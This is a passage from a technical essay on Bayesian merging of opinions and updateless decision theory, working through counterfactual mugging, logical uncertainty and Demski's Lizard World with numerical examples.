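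Weak merging also covers a more familiar case. Suppose A spreads probability evenly over all biases, and B is certain that the coin has a 0.65 chance of landing heads. Full merging is impossible because B is certain that the fraction of heads will tend to 0.65, while A gives that exact limit probability zero. But if B is right, A's probability of heads on the next toss, which is (1 + k)/(2 + n) after k heads in n tosses, will tend to 0.65, so A's forecasts for the next ten or hundred tosses will approach B's. For this, A only needs to give positive probability to every small range of biases around 0.65, not to 0.65 itself.

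Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* turns this idea into a general condition. A's prior must be "diffused around" B's, which means roughly that A gives positive probability to processes arbitrarily close to the one B believes in. This guarantees "almost weak merging", in which their near-future forecasts can still differ, but the share of times when they differ shrinks to zero.

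Kalai and Lehrer had earlier defended full absolute continuity with a stronger condition, the "grain of truth", which requires A's prior to be a mixture that gives the true process positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico object that this is reasonable only if A already knows a countable list of processes that includes the true one. If there are uncountably many candidates, A can't give all of them positive weight, and would need to know a great deal before the first observation to choose the right countable list. Diffusion avoids this difficulty because A's prior only has to cover processes close to the true one.

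If every payoff depends only on the next k observations, weak merging is also enough to bring the agents' valuations together. The earlier bound still holds when we replace the total variation distance with the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any event determined by those k observations. Two updating agents can therefore disagree completely about the infinite future and still assign almost the same value to each of their options.

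### Consensus or polarization

Two priors can also be partly compatible. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, start from the fact that any prior Q splits into two parts relative to P:

Q = δ · Q_a + (1 − δ) · Q_s

Q_a is absolutely continuous with respect to P, Q_s and P are mutually singular, and δ is a number between zero and one. Suppose that the observations eventually settle every event in question, and that every finite history B thinks possible is also possible for A. Then B must give probability δ to the total variation distance tending to 0, and probability 1 − δ to its tending to 1. This is the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. B cannot coherently give positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6, or to its oscillating forever without settling.

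To see why, suppose a biased coin decides whether the sequence comes from Q_a or Q_s. If it comes from Q_a, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging. If it comes from Q_s, the sequence belongs to an event that A has ruled out. B's probability for that event approaches 1, while A's remains zero.

For example, suppose A spreads probability evenly over all biases. B gives 90% to this same prior, and the remaining 10% to the coin's being exactly fair. Their total variation distance starts at only 0.10. The table shows what happens if half the tosses land heads:

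| Tosses | Forecast of heads, A and B | B's probability that the coin is exactly fair | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A is certain that the fraction of heads will settle somewhere other than 1/2, and B gives this a probability of 90%. If it does, B's probability for an exactly fair coin falls to zero and their opinions merge.

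Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the usual guarantee of consensus depends on absolute continuity, which rationality doesn't require. No single prior could be the standard for the others, because in a large enough space some priors will always fail to be absolutely continuous with respect to it. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how far apart two agents' probabilities are. It fails if one agent gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold when their probabilities are 1% and 99%.

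This seems right as a criticism of the claim that all rational agents must eventually agree. But polarization in this technical sense can be harmless. The agents in the table approach maximal disagreement, yet they make identical forecasts of the next toss.

### When the evidence never settles the question

The theorem concerns events in the sequence of observations. People often care about something they can't observe directly, and then they also need to know what the observations mean.

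Suppose an instrument shows a green or a red light each day to indicate whether a rock contains a certain mineral. With correct wiring, the light is green on 80% of days if the mineral is present and on 20% if it is absent. With backwards wiring, these percentages swap. A and B both start out 50% confident that the mineral is present, but A gives correct wiring a probability of 90% and B gives it 20%. Over many days, 80% of the lights are green. This could mean that the mineral is present and the wiring is correct, or that the mineral is absent and the wiring is backwards. A ends up 90% confident that the mineral is present, and B ends up 20% confident.

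The agents have identical priors over sequences of red and green lights, so the merging theorem applies, but it doesn't make them agree about the mineral. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence drives two agents further apart about a hypothesis exactly when the agent who already thinks the hypothesis more likely also thinks the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the other agent thinks the reverse. (If the agents start with equal credence in the hypothesis, either can fill either role.) The first green light meets this condition. A gives it a probability of 74% if the mineral is present and 26% if it is absent, while B gives it 32% and 68%.

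In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied agents who observe an infinite sequence of independent signals but are unsure how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. They found that even vanishing uncertainty about those likelihoods can produce substantial disagreement in the limit, as Danenberg (2026) explains in *Bayesian Polarization*.

Merging under Jeffrey's rule also depends on how an experience changes the agents' probabilities. The result in Huttegger (2015), *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, covers uncertain evidence that is "solid", meaning that an experience fixes the same new probability for both agents. Merging can fail when the evidence is "fluid", meaning that an experience only shifts each agent's earlier probability up or down.

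Danenberg shows that public evidence can also make two Bayesians disagree more on several questions at once. Suppose L and H are each unsure whether a liberal or a conservative policy is best on the economy and on immigration. L gives 3/8 to "liberal on both", 1/8 to "conservative on both", and 1/4 to each mixed answer. H has the same numbers with liberal and conservative swapped. They then learn that the same side is right on both issues, which rules out the mixed answers. L's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75% on each issue, while H's falls from 37.5% to 25%.

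More evidence of the same kind can't undo this, since it would only confirm that the answers go together. Lasting polarization of this sort requires evidence that leaves at least two possibilities permanently indistinguishable. In Danenberg's simplest case, with two issues and two answers to each, the only such evidence is that the issues are aligned.

Danenberg proves that shared evidence can never make two Bayesians diverge in opposite directions in the sense of stochastic dominance, a stronger condition that covers combinations of issues as well as each issue separately. When L becomes more confident in the liberal answer on each issue, for example, L's probability for "conservative on both" also rises, from 1/8 to 1/4. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had already proved the result for a single issue.

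### Certain of one's own success

Doob's theorem is the best-known guarantee that a Bayesian will find the truth, as opposed to agreeing with someone else. It states that, for any countably additive prior P and any hypothesis H that the full infinite sequence would settle, with P-probability one, P(H | h_n) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

Like the merging guarantee, this one is relative to the agent's own prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour observed in 1980 that Doob's result shows only that a rational Bayesian is certain they will find the truth, not that they will in fact find it.

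Neither Doob's theorem nor the merging theorem gives a deadline that holds for all priors. For a particular pair of compatible priors, B can calculate a number of tosses after which the gap will, with 99% probability, stay below a chosen size. But no number works for every pair, because for any number of tosses, we could choose a prior for B that would keep the agents far apart. Suppose A starts with Beta(1,1) and B with Beta(1, 1,000,000), and half the tosses land heads. After 1,000 tosses, A's forecast of heads is 0.5 and B's is 0.0005. After a million tosses, B's is only 0.25. Each agent is still certain that they will merge, because these priors agree about which events have probability zero.

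Defending Bayesianism by appeal to merging requires three premises. The agents must already agree about what has probability zero, their certainty that they will agree must be a good reason to expect agreement, and agreement must come soon enough to be useful. The theorem gives no deadline for agreement, which undermines the third premise. John Earman, who discussed this defence at length in 1992, raised doubts about the other two.

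On the first premise, Earman suggested that shared judgements about which events have probability zero might help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make agreement within a community true partly by definition, and would not show that actual scientists meet the condition. On the second, Earman complained that "almost surely" can be used to sweep unpleasant facts under the rug. The agent's prior determines which sequences are ignored, and a critic who distrusts that prior has no reason to ignore them.

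Gordon Belot takes the second complaint further. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. By Doob's theorem, a Bayesian must be certain of converging to the truth about any hypothesis that the full sequence would settle.
2. For some hypotheses, an open-minded Bayesian will fail to converge on a "typical" sequence.
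3. A rational agent should be allowed to give some probability to a kind of failure that is typical.
4. Bayesianism forbids this, so it is a poor account of rationality.

The second step depends on a topological meaning of "typical". Let H be the hypothesis that from some point on, every toss lands tails. Suppose an agent gives H a probability of 50%, spread over all the sequences that end in unbroken tails, and gives the other 50% to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. An adversary who chooses the tosses plays tails until the agent's probability for H exceeds 90%, then plays an irregular mixture of heads and tails until it drops below 10%, and then starts again. The adversary can always do this because no finite history rules out either hypothesis. Heads keep appearing, so H is false, but the agent's probability for H never converges.

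Any finite history can continue in this way. In topology, a set of sequences counts as typical if it contains the intersection of countably many open, dense sets. A set is open if the first finitely many tosses of each sequence in it guarantee that the sequence belongs to the set, and dense if every finite history can be extended to a sequence in it. The sequences on which this agent fails form a typical set, yet the agent gives that set probability zero.

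One can resist the third step by denying that topological typicality has any bearing on probability. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the fraction of heads never converges. Someone certain that a fair coin will land heads half the time in the long run would then be just as arrogant as Belot's Bayesian, but most people wouldn't consider that certainty a serious fault.

Adam Elga's 2016 reply targets the first step. Doob's theorem requires countable additivity, and an agent whose prior is only finitely additive can give positive probability to failing to converge to the truth. In the alarm example, A thinks there is an even chance of never finding out whether the alarm will ring.

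However, *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the modest priors proposed by Elga, and similar ones proposed by Nielsen and Stewart, allow an agent to become certain of something false. For instance, suppose an alarm is sure to ring, and one of two mechanisms sets the day. The first gives successive days probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the second gives each day probability zero. An agent thinks the two mechanisms are equally likely. Whatever day the alarm rings, the agent becomes certain that the first mechanism set it, even if the second one did. The agent therefore starts out 50% confident that it will become certain of something false.

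Simon Huttegger's reply to Belot keeps countable additivity and considers large but finite numbers of observations. At any finite stage, the agent can admit that it may be badly wrong. For example, the agent facing the adversary gives some probability to ending up over 90% confident in H after 1,000 tosses when H is false. It is certain of success only over the whole infinite sequence, which it will never finish observing. This makes the arrogance less worrying in practice, though it still doesn't give a deadline for convergence.

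How often Belot's problem arises depends on the hypotheses being investigated. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, so a Bayesian's expectation of success agrees with Belot's own standard. But every sufficiently complex class also includes problems for which convergence is atypical.

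## When an updateless agent still learns from evidence

The merging theorem is about conditional probabilities, which an updateless agent doesn't use to choose. But in a large class of decision problems, the policy that scores highest under its evaluation prior is the one an updating agent would follow. In these problems, the choices of two updateless agents converge just as those of two updating agents do.

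### When payoffs stay within their branch

Suppose an agent receives a history, takes one act and collects a payoff. We can sort the possible worlds into groups, one for each history h, so that the group for h contains the worlds in which the agent would receive h. Suppose also that the agent's policy has no influence on which world is actual, and that the payoff in each world depends only on the act the agent takes in that world. Before any observation, the value of a policy π is

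V(π) = Σ_h Σ_{w in h} P(w) · U(w, π(h))

where π(h) is the act that π prescribes for h. Every world w in the group for h satisfies P(w) = P(h) · P(w | h), so

V(π) = Σ_h P(h) · [Σ_w P(w | h) · U(w, π(h))]

The value has split into one term per history. The act for h appears in the term for h and nowhere else, so the agent can choose it without looking at the rest of the policy. P(h) multiplies the score of every act at h by the same positive number, which can't change which act scores highest. The part in brackets is the act's expected utility under the conditioned probabilities, and this is what an updating agent maximises. So at every history of positive probability, the best policy prescribes an act that an updating agent with the same prior would choose. (If two acts tie, the agents may break the tie differently. If P(h) is zero, the term vanishes and the prior leaves the act open.)

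In the game with the bag of two coins, copying the toss earns an expected 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $5 = $5, and always guessing heads earns an expected 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $3 = $4. The second policy earns less only after tails, and the agent can correct that guess without changing its guess after heads.

Peter M. Brown used the same algebra in 1976 to defend conditioning. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out his reasoning. An agent that has conditioned on its evidence E picks an act with at least as high an expected utility given E as any alternative. If we multiply both sides of that inequality by the prior probability of E and add up over all the evidence the agent might receive, we find that, by its prior, the agent expects to do at least as well by planning to condition as by planning to follow any other updating rule. Brown's conclusion favours updating, but the plan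 he evaluates is a policy in the updateless sense.

Most agents act more than once, and an early act may change later payoffs or even later observations, but the result still holds. A policy's choices from h onward can't affect the probability of reaching h, which depends only on earlier acts, or the payoffs in branches that never pass through h. The policy's value is therefore a term that doesn't depend on the continuation from h, plus P(h) times the expected utility of the continuation given h. So the best policy has the best available continuation at every history it reaches with positive probability. An updating agent finds the same continuation if it works backwards from its last decision and accounts for its later choices at each earlier one. In McAllister's notation, where the policy affects the probabilities, the corresponding condition is that the probability of an execution history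 depends only on the outputs that occur in it.

An agent that plans ahead in such a problem has no reason to stop its later self from updating. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the general question of when agents maintain their properties over time, which they call "tiling". They sketch results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory.

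The proof also assumes that the agent remembers its history. Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations* describes a robot that travels to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. Passing through the gate erases its memory of the route, and nothing on the other side reveals which way it came. Judged by a prior from before the toss, the most accurate design leaves the robot 50% confident of each route on arrival. But if the robot is already on the mountain path and can choose how its beliefs will change at the gate, it should plan to stay confident that it came by the mountains. The best plan before the toss therefore conflicts with the best plan on the path, even though no predictor is involved. Because its memory is erased, the robot must have the same belief in both branches, which links them much as a predictor would.

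Game theorists call the missing condition perfect recall. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) examined whether optimal plans remain consistent over time without it. In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) proposed a "constrained" form of time consistency that every optimal strategy satisfies, even when the agent forgets. With perfect recall, this reduces to ordinary time consistency.

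### Merging carries over

Suppose two updateless agents with priors P and Q face a problem of this kind, with utilities between 0 and M. After n observations, each takes the act that its updating counterpart would take. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, their conditional opinions merge with Q-probability one and, by the earlier bound, each thinks the other's act gives up at most 2M · d_n in expected utility given the history.

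In the $8 guessing game, each of the Beta agents A and B therefore follows the same guessing rule whether it is updateless or updating. Their evaluation priors still differ as much as ever about how probable each history was. These probabilities are the P(h) and Q(h) that factor out, so they affect how much a history contributes to the value of the whole policy but not which act is best there.

The limits of merging also apply to updateless agents. Two who are certain of different coins will keep guessing differently, for the same reason that two updating agents would.

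### The most accurate plan for belief

Beliefs can take the place of acts in the proof. Suppose an agent decides in advance what probabilities it will adopt after each history, and the payoff is the accuracy of those probabilities. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the unique updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, the value of holding particular beliefs in a particular world. The version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* requires the measure of epistemic utility to be strictly proper, which means that an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others.

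The quadratic score is strictly proper. If an agent gives heads a probability of x, its penalty is (1 − x)² when the coin lands heads and x² when it lands tails. Applied to the forecast of the second toss in the bag-of-coins game, the prior ranks three plans as follows:

| Plan | Probability of heads after heads | Probability of heads after tails | Expected penalty under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
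| Ignore the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Condition | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.234 |
| Overreact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.250 |

An agent that treats the first toss as proof of which coin is in play does no better than one that ignores the toss. An updateless agent whose only payoff is this penalty would announce the conditioned probabilities, as Dai's program did with the urn and a logarithmic score.

Philosophers have described the step from prior to posterior in two ways that closely match the updating and updateless sums. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew have the agent average only over the worlds where its evidence is true. Dmitri Gallow has it average over all worlds, but give every possible set of beliefs the same neutral value where the evidence is false. Both methods lead to conditioning. An updateless agent without cross-branch payoffs gets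 Gallow's result without changing its values, because its act at a given history makes no difference in the worlds that history rules out, so those worlds add the same constant to every option.

*Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2017) shows that Greaves and Wallace's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will learn only truths, and that the propositions it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Ordinary evidence may not meet these conditions. Someone who turns on a radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could also be raining there while the radio gives only static. Schoenfield proved that, in general, the plan that maximizes expected accuracy is to condition on having learned a proposition, rather than on the proposition itself. If the station mentions Singapore's weather mainly when there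 are floods, hearing that it is raining there should raise the probability of a flood more than the rain alone would.

The proof for policies already accounts for this, since it groups worlds by the history the agent receives in them. In counterfactual mugging, the relevant event is that Omega announced tails. The agent can treat this as equivalent to the coin landing tails only because it trusts Omega.

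The splitting also requires expected utility to be a plain weighted sum. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow found that under Lara Buchak's alternative, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the best advance plan is to follow a different updating rule. With ordinary expected utility, free evidence can't lower the value of the best policy, because a policy that ignores the evidence remains available. This reasoning underlies I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. In the coin game, watching the toss raises the value of the best policy from $4 to $5, whether or not the agent updates.

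All of this fails if beliefs can influence what they are about. The encyclopedia describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition X is true. If you give X a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, which is incoherent because they should sum to one, the mind-reader makes X true. If you hold any other beliefs, the mind-reader makes X false when your probability for X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. On the quadratic score, added up over X and its negation, the incoherent beliefs get a penalty of 0.05, while coherent beliefs get at least 0.5. Some philosophers restrict the accuracy argument to cases without such influence, others apply different principles to beliefs than to acts, and a few give up the argument. For an updateless agent, cross-branch payoffs cause the corresponding problem.

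### The price of a payoff in another branch

This derivation is original to this reference. Suppose an agent at history h can take a default act or an alternative. In the worlds where it receives h, taking the alternative lowers its expected utility by c. In the worlds where it receives h' instead, being disposed to take the alternative at h raises its expected utility by g, perhaps because a predictor there rewards agents with that disposition. The rest of the policy stays fixed, and the choice affects nothing else.

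Switching from the default to the costly act changes the value of the policy by

P(h') · g − P(h) · c

so the switch pays when

[P(h') / P(h)] · g > c

The ratio P(h')/P(h) works like an exchange rate between the branches. Let s be the last shared history of h and h', the longest history they have in common before they part. Then P(h) = P(s) · P(h | s) and P(h') = P(s) · P(h' | s). The factor P(s) cancels, which leaves

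P(h') / P(h) = P(h' | s) / P(h | s)

The right-hand side is the odds of h' against h under the agent's conditioned probabilities at s. An updateless agent therefore weighs a benefit in another branch by the odds it would have given when the two branches split.

The comparison uses evidence from three points in the tree. The agent computes c with probabilities conditioned on h, so everything it has seen helps it judge the effects of its act in its own branch. It computes g with probabilities conditioned on h' and the exchange rate with probabilities conditioned only on s. If the evidence before s brought two agents into agreement about how events would continue, they will use nearly the same exchange rate, provided neither h nor h' was very improbable at s. If they still disagreed at s, they can't use what they learn later at h to revise the rate.

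When the act at h affects several other branches, the formula has a term for each one, with the odds taken at the last history that branch shares with h. The effects may also depend on what the policy prescribes elsewhere. In the earlier game with the choice of $10 or $20, changing one entry of "always $10" makes the policy worse, but changing both makes it better, so there we have to compare whole policies.

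### A toss with no shared evidence behind it

In counterfactual mugging, h is "tails", h' is "heads", and the two branches diverge at the start. The exchange rate is therefore the prior odds of heads, and the formula gives the same threshold as before, 1/101.

An updateless agent whose prior for heads is 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so it weighs the full $10,000 prize against the $100 charge and pays. An updateless agent whose prior is 0.005 has odds of 1 to 199, so it weighs the prize as only about $50, less than the charge, and refuses.

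Suppose the priors differ only about the coin. The total variation distance between the agents' opinions is 0.495 before the toss. When both learn that the coin landed tails, it drops to zero, so their opinions have merged completely. The agents still act differently when Omega asks for the money, and waiting won't change this, because every later history in the tails branch split from the heads branch at the same toss.

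If P is the first agent's prior and Q is the second's, the likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h) from the proof of the merging theorem is 1.99 for tails and 0.01 for heads. These numbers don't affect an updating agent's forecasts, because the ratio is constant within each branch and cancels when the agent conditions. Updateless agents compare across branches, where the ratios differ, so their disagreement remains, and their exchange rates differ by a factor of 0.01/1.99 = 1/199.

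The claim that the first agent pays also assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior sways its decision in this situation. Demski points out this assumption in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* and doubts that it is plausible for an updateless agent. Each additional branch in which someone rewards or punishes paying adds another term to the formula.

### A toss after a hundred shared ones

A predictor can also arrive late. Suppose A and B watch 100 tosses of their coin, and a predictor then tosses the same coin once more. On tails, it asks for $300. On heads, it pays $700 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The last shared history is now the record of 100 tosses, so each agent uses its conditioned forecast p of heads. Paying is worth

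$700 · p − $300 · (1 − p) = $1,000 · p − $300

and the threshold is 0.3.

| Shared tosses | Heads | A's forecast | B's forecast | Value of paying, by A | Value of paying, by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | +$200 | −$200 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.464 | +$200 | +$164 |
| 100 | 31 | 0.314 | 0.291 | +$14 | −$9 |

With no shared tosses, A pays and B refuses. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, both pay, though neither has changed its evaluation prior. A's policy from the start was to pay after at least 30 heads, and B's was to pay after at least 33. B is indifferent at exactly 32, so they are sure to act differently only after 30 or 31 heads. A's prior gives this a probability of about 2% and B's about 1%, and in those cases neither thinks much money is at stake.

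Both agents still differ from an updating agent, which would refuse to pay once it saw tails. So an updateless agent's prior can wash out even in a problem where being updateless matters.

The order of events matters. Suppose the predictor makes its toss first, and on heads immediately pays $700, but only to agents who would pay on tails whatever they saw afterwards. The coin lands tails. A and B then watch 100 more tosses, of which 50 land heads, and the predictor asks for its $300. An agent that would pay after some runs of tosses and refuse after others could never win the $700, so the only policies worth considering are always paying and never paying. Always paying has an expected value of $200 under A's prior and −$200 under B's, so A pays and B refuses. B refuses even though it now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 46%, which would make the gamble favorable, because its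 evaluation prior still puts the chance of heads on the first toss at 10%.

Evidence that arrives after the branches part can still affect the exchange rate when both linked branches contain it. Suppose that the predictor also waits for 100 more tosses on heads, and then pays if the agent would have paid on tails followed by the same run. The agent now compares "heads, then this run" with "tails, then this run". A coin that favours heads makes both heads on the first toss and a run with many heads more probable. Since the order of the tosses makes no difference to either prior, the odds are the same as if the run had come first. For B, the odds after a run with 50 heads are 51 to 59, well above the 3 to 7 it needs, so B pays.

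### A record that only a fraud leaves behind

Agents often care whether a supposed predictor is real. Suppose the agent's prior gives a real predictor probability r and a fraud probability 1 − r. The real predictor tosses a fair coin and follows the terms of counterfactual mugging. The fraud always announces tails, asks for $100 and never pays anyone. Half of all frauds leave a record of their past dealings that the agent will see before deciding. A real predictor never leaves such a record, and never simulates the agent looking at one when making its prediction.

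The agent has to plan for two situations. When the predictor asks and there is no record, a policy of paying wins $10,000 with probability r/2. It costs $100 with probability r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is always 1/2. This part of the policy is worth $5,000 · r − $50. When the record is there, paying costs $100 with probability (1 − r)/2 and gains nothing anywhere. With r = 0.8, the four policies have these values:

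| Policy | Value under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always pay | $3,940 |
| Pay unless the record appears | $3,950 |
| Pay only if the record appears | −$10 |
| Always refuse | $0 |

An agent with r = 0.8 pays when there is no record, and one with r = 0.005 refuses. After seeing the record, both refuse, as would any updateless agent that gives frauds some probability. Refusing at that history loses nothing in the worlds with a real predictor, because neither the agent nor any simulation of it reaches that history in those worlds. This makes g zero, so multiplying it by the exchange rate still gives zero. The agent with r = 0.8 has learned that it faces a fraud and refuses accordingly, although its evaluation prior still gives a real predictor a probability of 80%.

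This changes if the real predictor simulates the agent looking at a forged record and, on heads, pays only agents who would hand over the $100 even then. (This ignores the possibility that the agent is itself the simulation.) The policy of paying unless the record appears now never wins the prize, and its value falls to −$50, while always paying is still worth $3,940. So the agent that started at r = 0.8 hands $100 to someone it is certain is a fraud. Paying after the record costs 0.1 × $100 = $10 in prior expectation, so even if most real predictors ignore the record, the agent still pays as long as its prior gives a little over 0.1% to facing a real predictor that runs this test and tosses heads.

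### Links that form after the evidence

We can combine the proof for separate branches with the formula for linked ones. Let s range over the histories of length n, and suppose that payoffs may link branches that share the same s but never branches that differ in their first n observations. The value of a policy then splits as

V(π) = Σ_s P(s) · V_s(π_s)

where π_s is the part of the policy that covers s and everything after it, and V_s is its expected utility given s. The factor P(s) comes out as before. The agent therefore behaves like one that conditions on s, makes a complete plan for the rest of the problem, and sticks to that plan. Predictors may appear later and link the remaining branches in any way they like.

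If utilities lie between 0 and M, two agents' values for any such plan differ by at most M · d_n, because a plan's expected utility given s depends on the agent's conditional probabilities in the same way an act's does. Each agent therefore expects to lose at most 2M · d_n by following the other's plan instead of its own, and this bound shrinks to zero as their opinions merge. So for two updateless agents with compatible priors and bounded utilities, washout can fail only where payoffs in one branch depend on choices in another branch that split off before the evidence came.

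## How unrealised branches keep their influence on an updateless agent

In the examples so far, an updateless agent makes only a single payment because of its link to a branch that split off before the evidence came. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives examples in which the agent gives up more. In one, the agent pays every week for as long as it lives, and in another it gives way to a world that it knows is not the actual one.

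### A hundred payments on one toss

In the first example, Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the agent pays $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the tails branch and paid the agent $10,000 for each week the simulated agent handed over $100.

Demski assumes that utility is linear in dollars and that the agent discounts later weeks, which keeps the totals finite. Let x_n be 1 if the policy pays in week n and 0 if it refuses, and let δ be the weekly discount factor, a number slightly below one. The policy is then worth

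Σ_n δ^n · x_n · (1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100) = Σ_n δ^n · x_n · $4,950

Each week adds a term to the policy's expected value, and that term is positive whenever the agent pays. Discounting makes the hundredth term smaller than the first but can't make it negative, because it shrinks the prize and the charge by the same factor. A policy of paying for a year and then stopping is therefore worth more than never paying and less than always paying. The agent judges the hundredth payment exactly as it judged the first, because it still weighs the two branches by the even odds at the toss.

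If Omega instead tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always pays would lose money over 100 weeks only if every toss landed tails, ignoring the discount, because the winnings from one heads exceed the losses from 99 tails. With one toss for all 100 weeks, the agent is equally likely to lose $10,000 or gain $1,000,000. The expected gain is $495,000 in both versions, so an updateless agent with linear utility has no reason to prefer either.

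Linear utility matters here because an agent with $10,000 in the bank and logarithmic utility, for which each dollar counts for more as its wealth falls, would plan to stop after about 50 payments. It would stop because it was running short of money, not because it had known for a year how the coin landed.

Demski expects that by the hundredth week many readers will feel foolish paying for a heads branch that never happened. But Wei Dai commented that the agent's behaviour seemed fine to him, and another reader saw no difference between this story and one in which Omega appears once and asks for a recurring payment. Demski later granted that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. That seems right, since the example gives people who think one payment is rational no new reason to stop paying.

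### A digit of pi

Demski then replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π, and again Omega uses the same digit every week. Nesov had posed the one-off version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, where Omega asks for the money if the 10,000th decimal digit of π is even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably assign probability 1/2 to its being even. Once they have calculated it, the other branch looks impossible as well as unrealised, because the digit couldn't have been different without contradiction.

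*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying anyway. An AI has to write a program, P, that will face Omega's demand on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of π, but P will be able to, and whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether P pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With odd and even equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the AI writes a P that pays, even when the answer is as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that wants to act as it would have programmed a successor to act must therefore keep its probabilities fixed for mathematical statements as well as for coins.

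One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that the problem makes sense, because if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, and an agent that verified it properly would have found that it was odd. Another suggested that Omega could go by whichever of two statements has the shorter proof: "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Both are trivially true when the digit is odd.

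Another objection in the same discussion was that a mathematical discovery can change the collection of possible worlds an updateless agent considers, whereas observations ordinarily tell the agent where it is within a fixed collection. It isn't clear that the agent should keep using the old collection after such a discovery, so the commenter leaned towards not paying. Someone on the other side imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the answer then feels like the same kind of ignorance as not knowing what is in the safe.

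Whether the agent should pay also depends on how hard the digit is to compute. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the judgement that an agent too weak to calculate the digit should agree to pay. An agent that had already calculated it when it chose its policy would know that paying would only lose it $100, so it would refuse. The answer changes with which calculations the agent finished before it fixed its weights, and the updateless rule doesn't specify which ones those should be.

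### Lizard World

In Demski's second example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World. The lizards there value updating for its own sake. They reward any agent whose policy matches what an updating agent would do if it ignored the lizards' reward. The agent is in fact on Earth, which has no such lizards, and Omega offers it an ordinary counterfactual mugging.

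If the lizards' reward is worth R dollars, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on Earth | Value if Earth is actual (1/2) | Value if Lizard World is actual (1/2) | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega if asked | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | $0 | R | R/2 |

The agent refuses whenever R exceeds $4,950, because the lizards' offer is also a counterfactual mugging and is then the better of the two. It refuses even if it is completely certain that it is on Earth, because that certainty doesn't enter the calculation.

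If the agent's prior probability for Lizard World is ℓ, it refuses when ℓ · R is greater than (1 − ℓ) · $4,950. The reward R would have to exceed $490,050 at a probability of 1%, and about $4.95 billion at one in a million.

Because of creatures it knows don't exist, the updateless agent here refuses to pay Omega, just as an updating agent would. It therefore loses the advantage that made people want to be updateless.

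Demski's worry extends well beyond the lizard example. An agent that has a lot to learn needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to the simpler ones. Such a prior includes many worlds in which someone rewards the agent for behaving strangely in other worlds, and Demski concludes that the agent will probably obey "random imperatives" from those worlds instead of learning.

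One reader objected that for every world that rewards an act there may be another that punishes it. The rewards and punishments might then cancel, since the agent multiplies each by its prior weight and acts on the total. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He made the weaker claim that in many situations such worlds will probably influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch. Neither gives a calculation for a realistic prior, so this claim remains a guess about how much is left after the cancelling.

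### Why more evidence can make matters worse

A small prior weight for Lizard World does not always keep the agent safe. Suppose the weight is one in a million and nearly all the rest goes to Earth, where someone tosses a fair coin 40 times in front of the agent and then offers it two acts, one of which is worse by $100. Nobody tosses coins in Lizard World, but the lizards there simulate the agent looking at one particular record of 40 tosses and reward it if it would choose the worse act after that record.

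Every record of 40 fair tosses has a probability of 1/2^40, or about 9 in 10 trillion. Lizard World, at one in a million, outweighs any one of them by about 1.1 million to one. By the odds formula, the agent picks the worse act if

1/1,000,000 × reward > 1/2^40 × $100

which requires a reward of about nine thousandths of a cent. The same calculation for shorter records gives:

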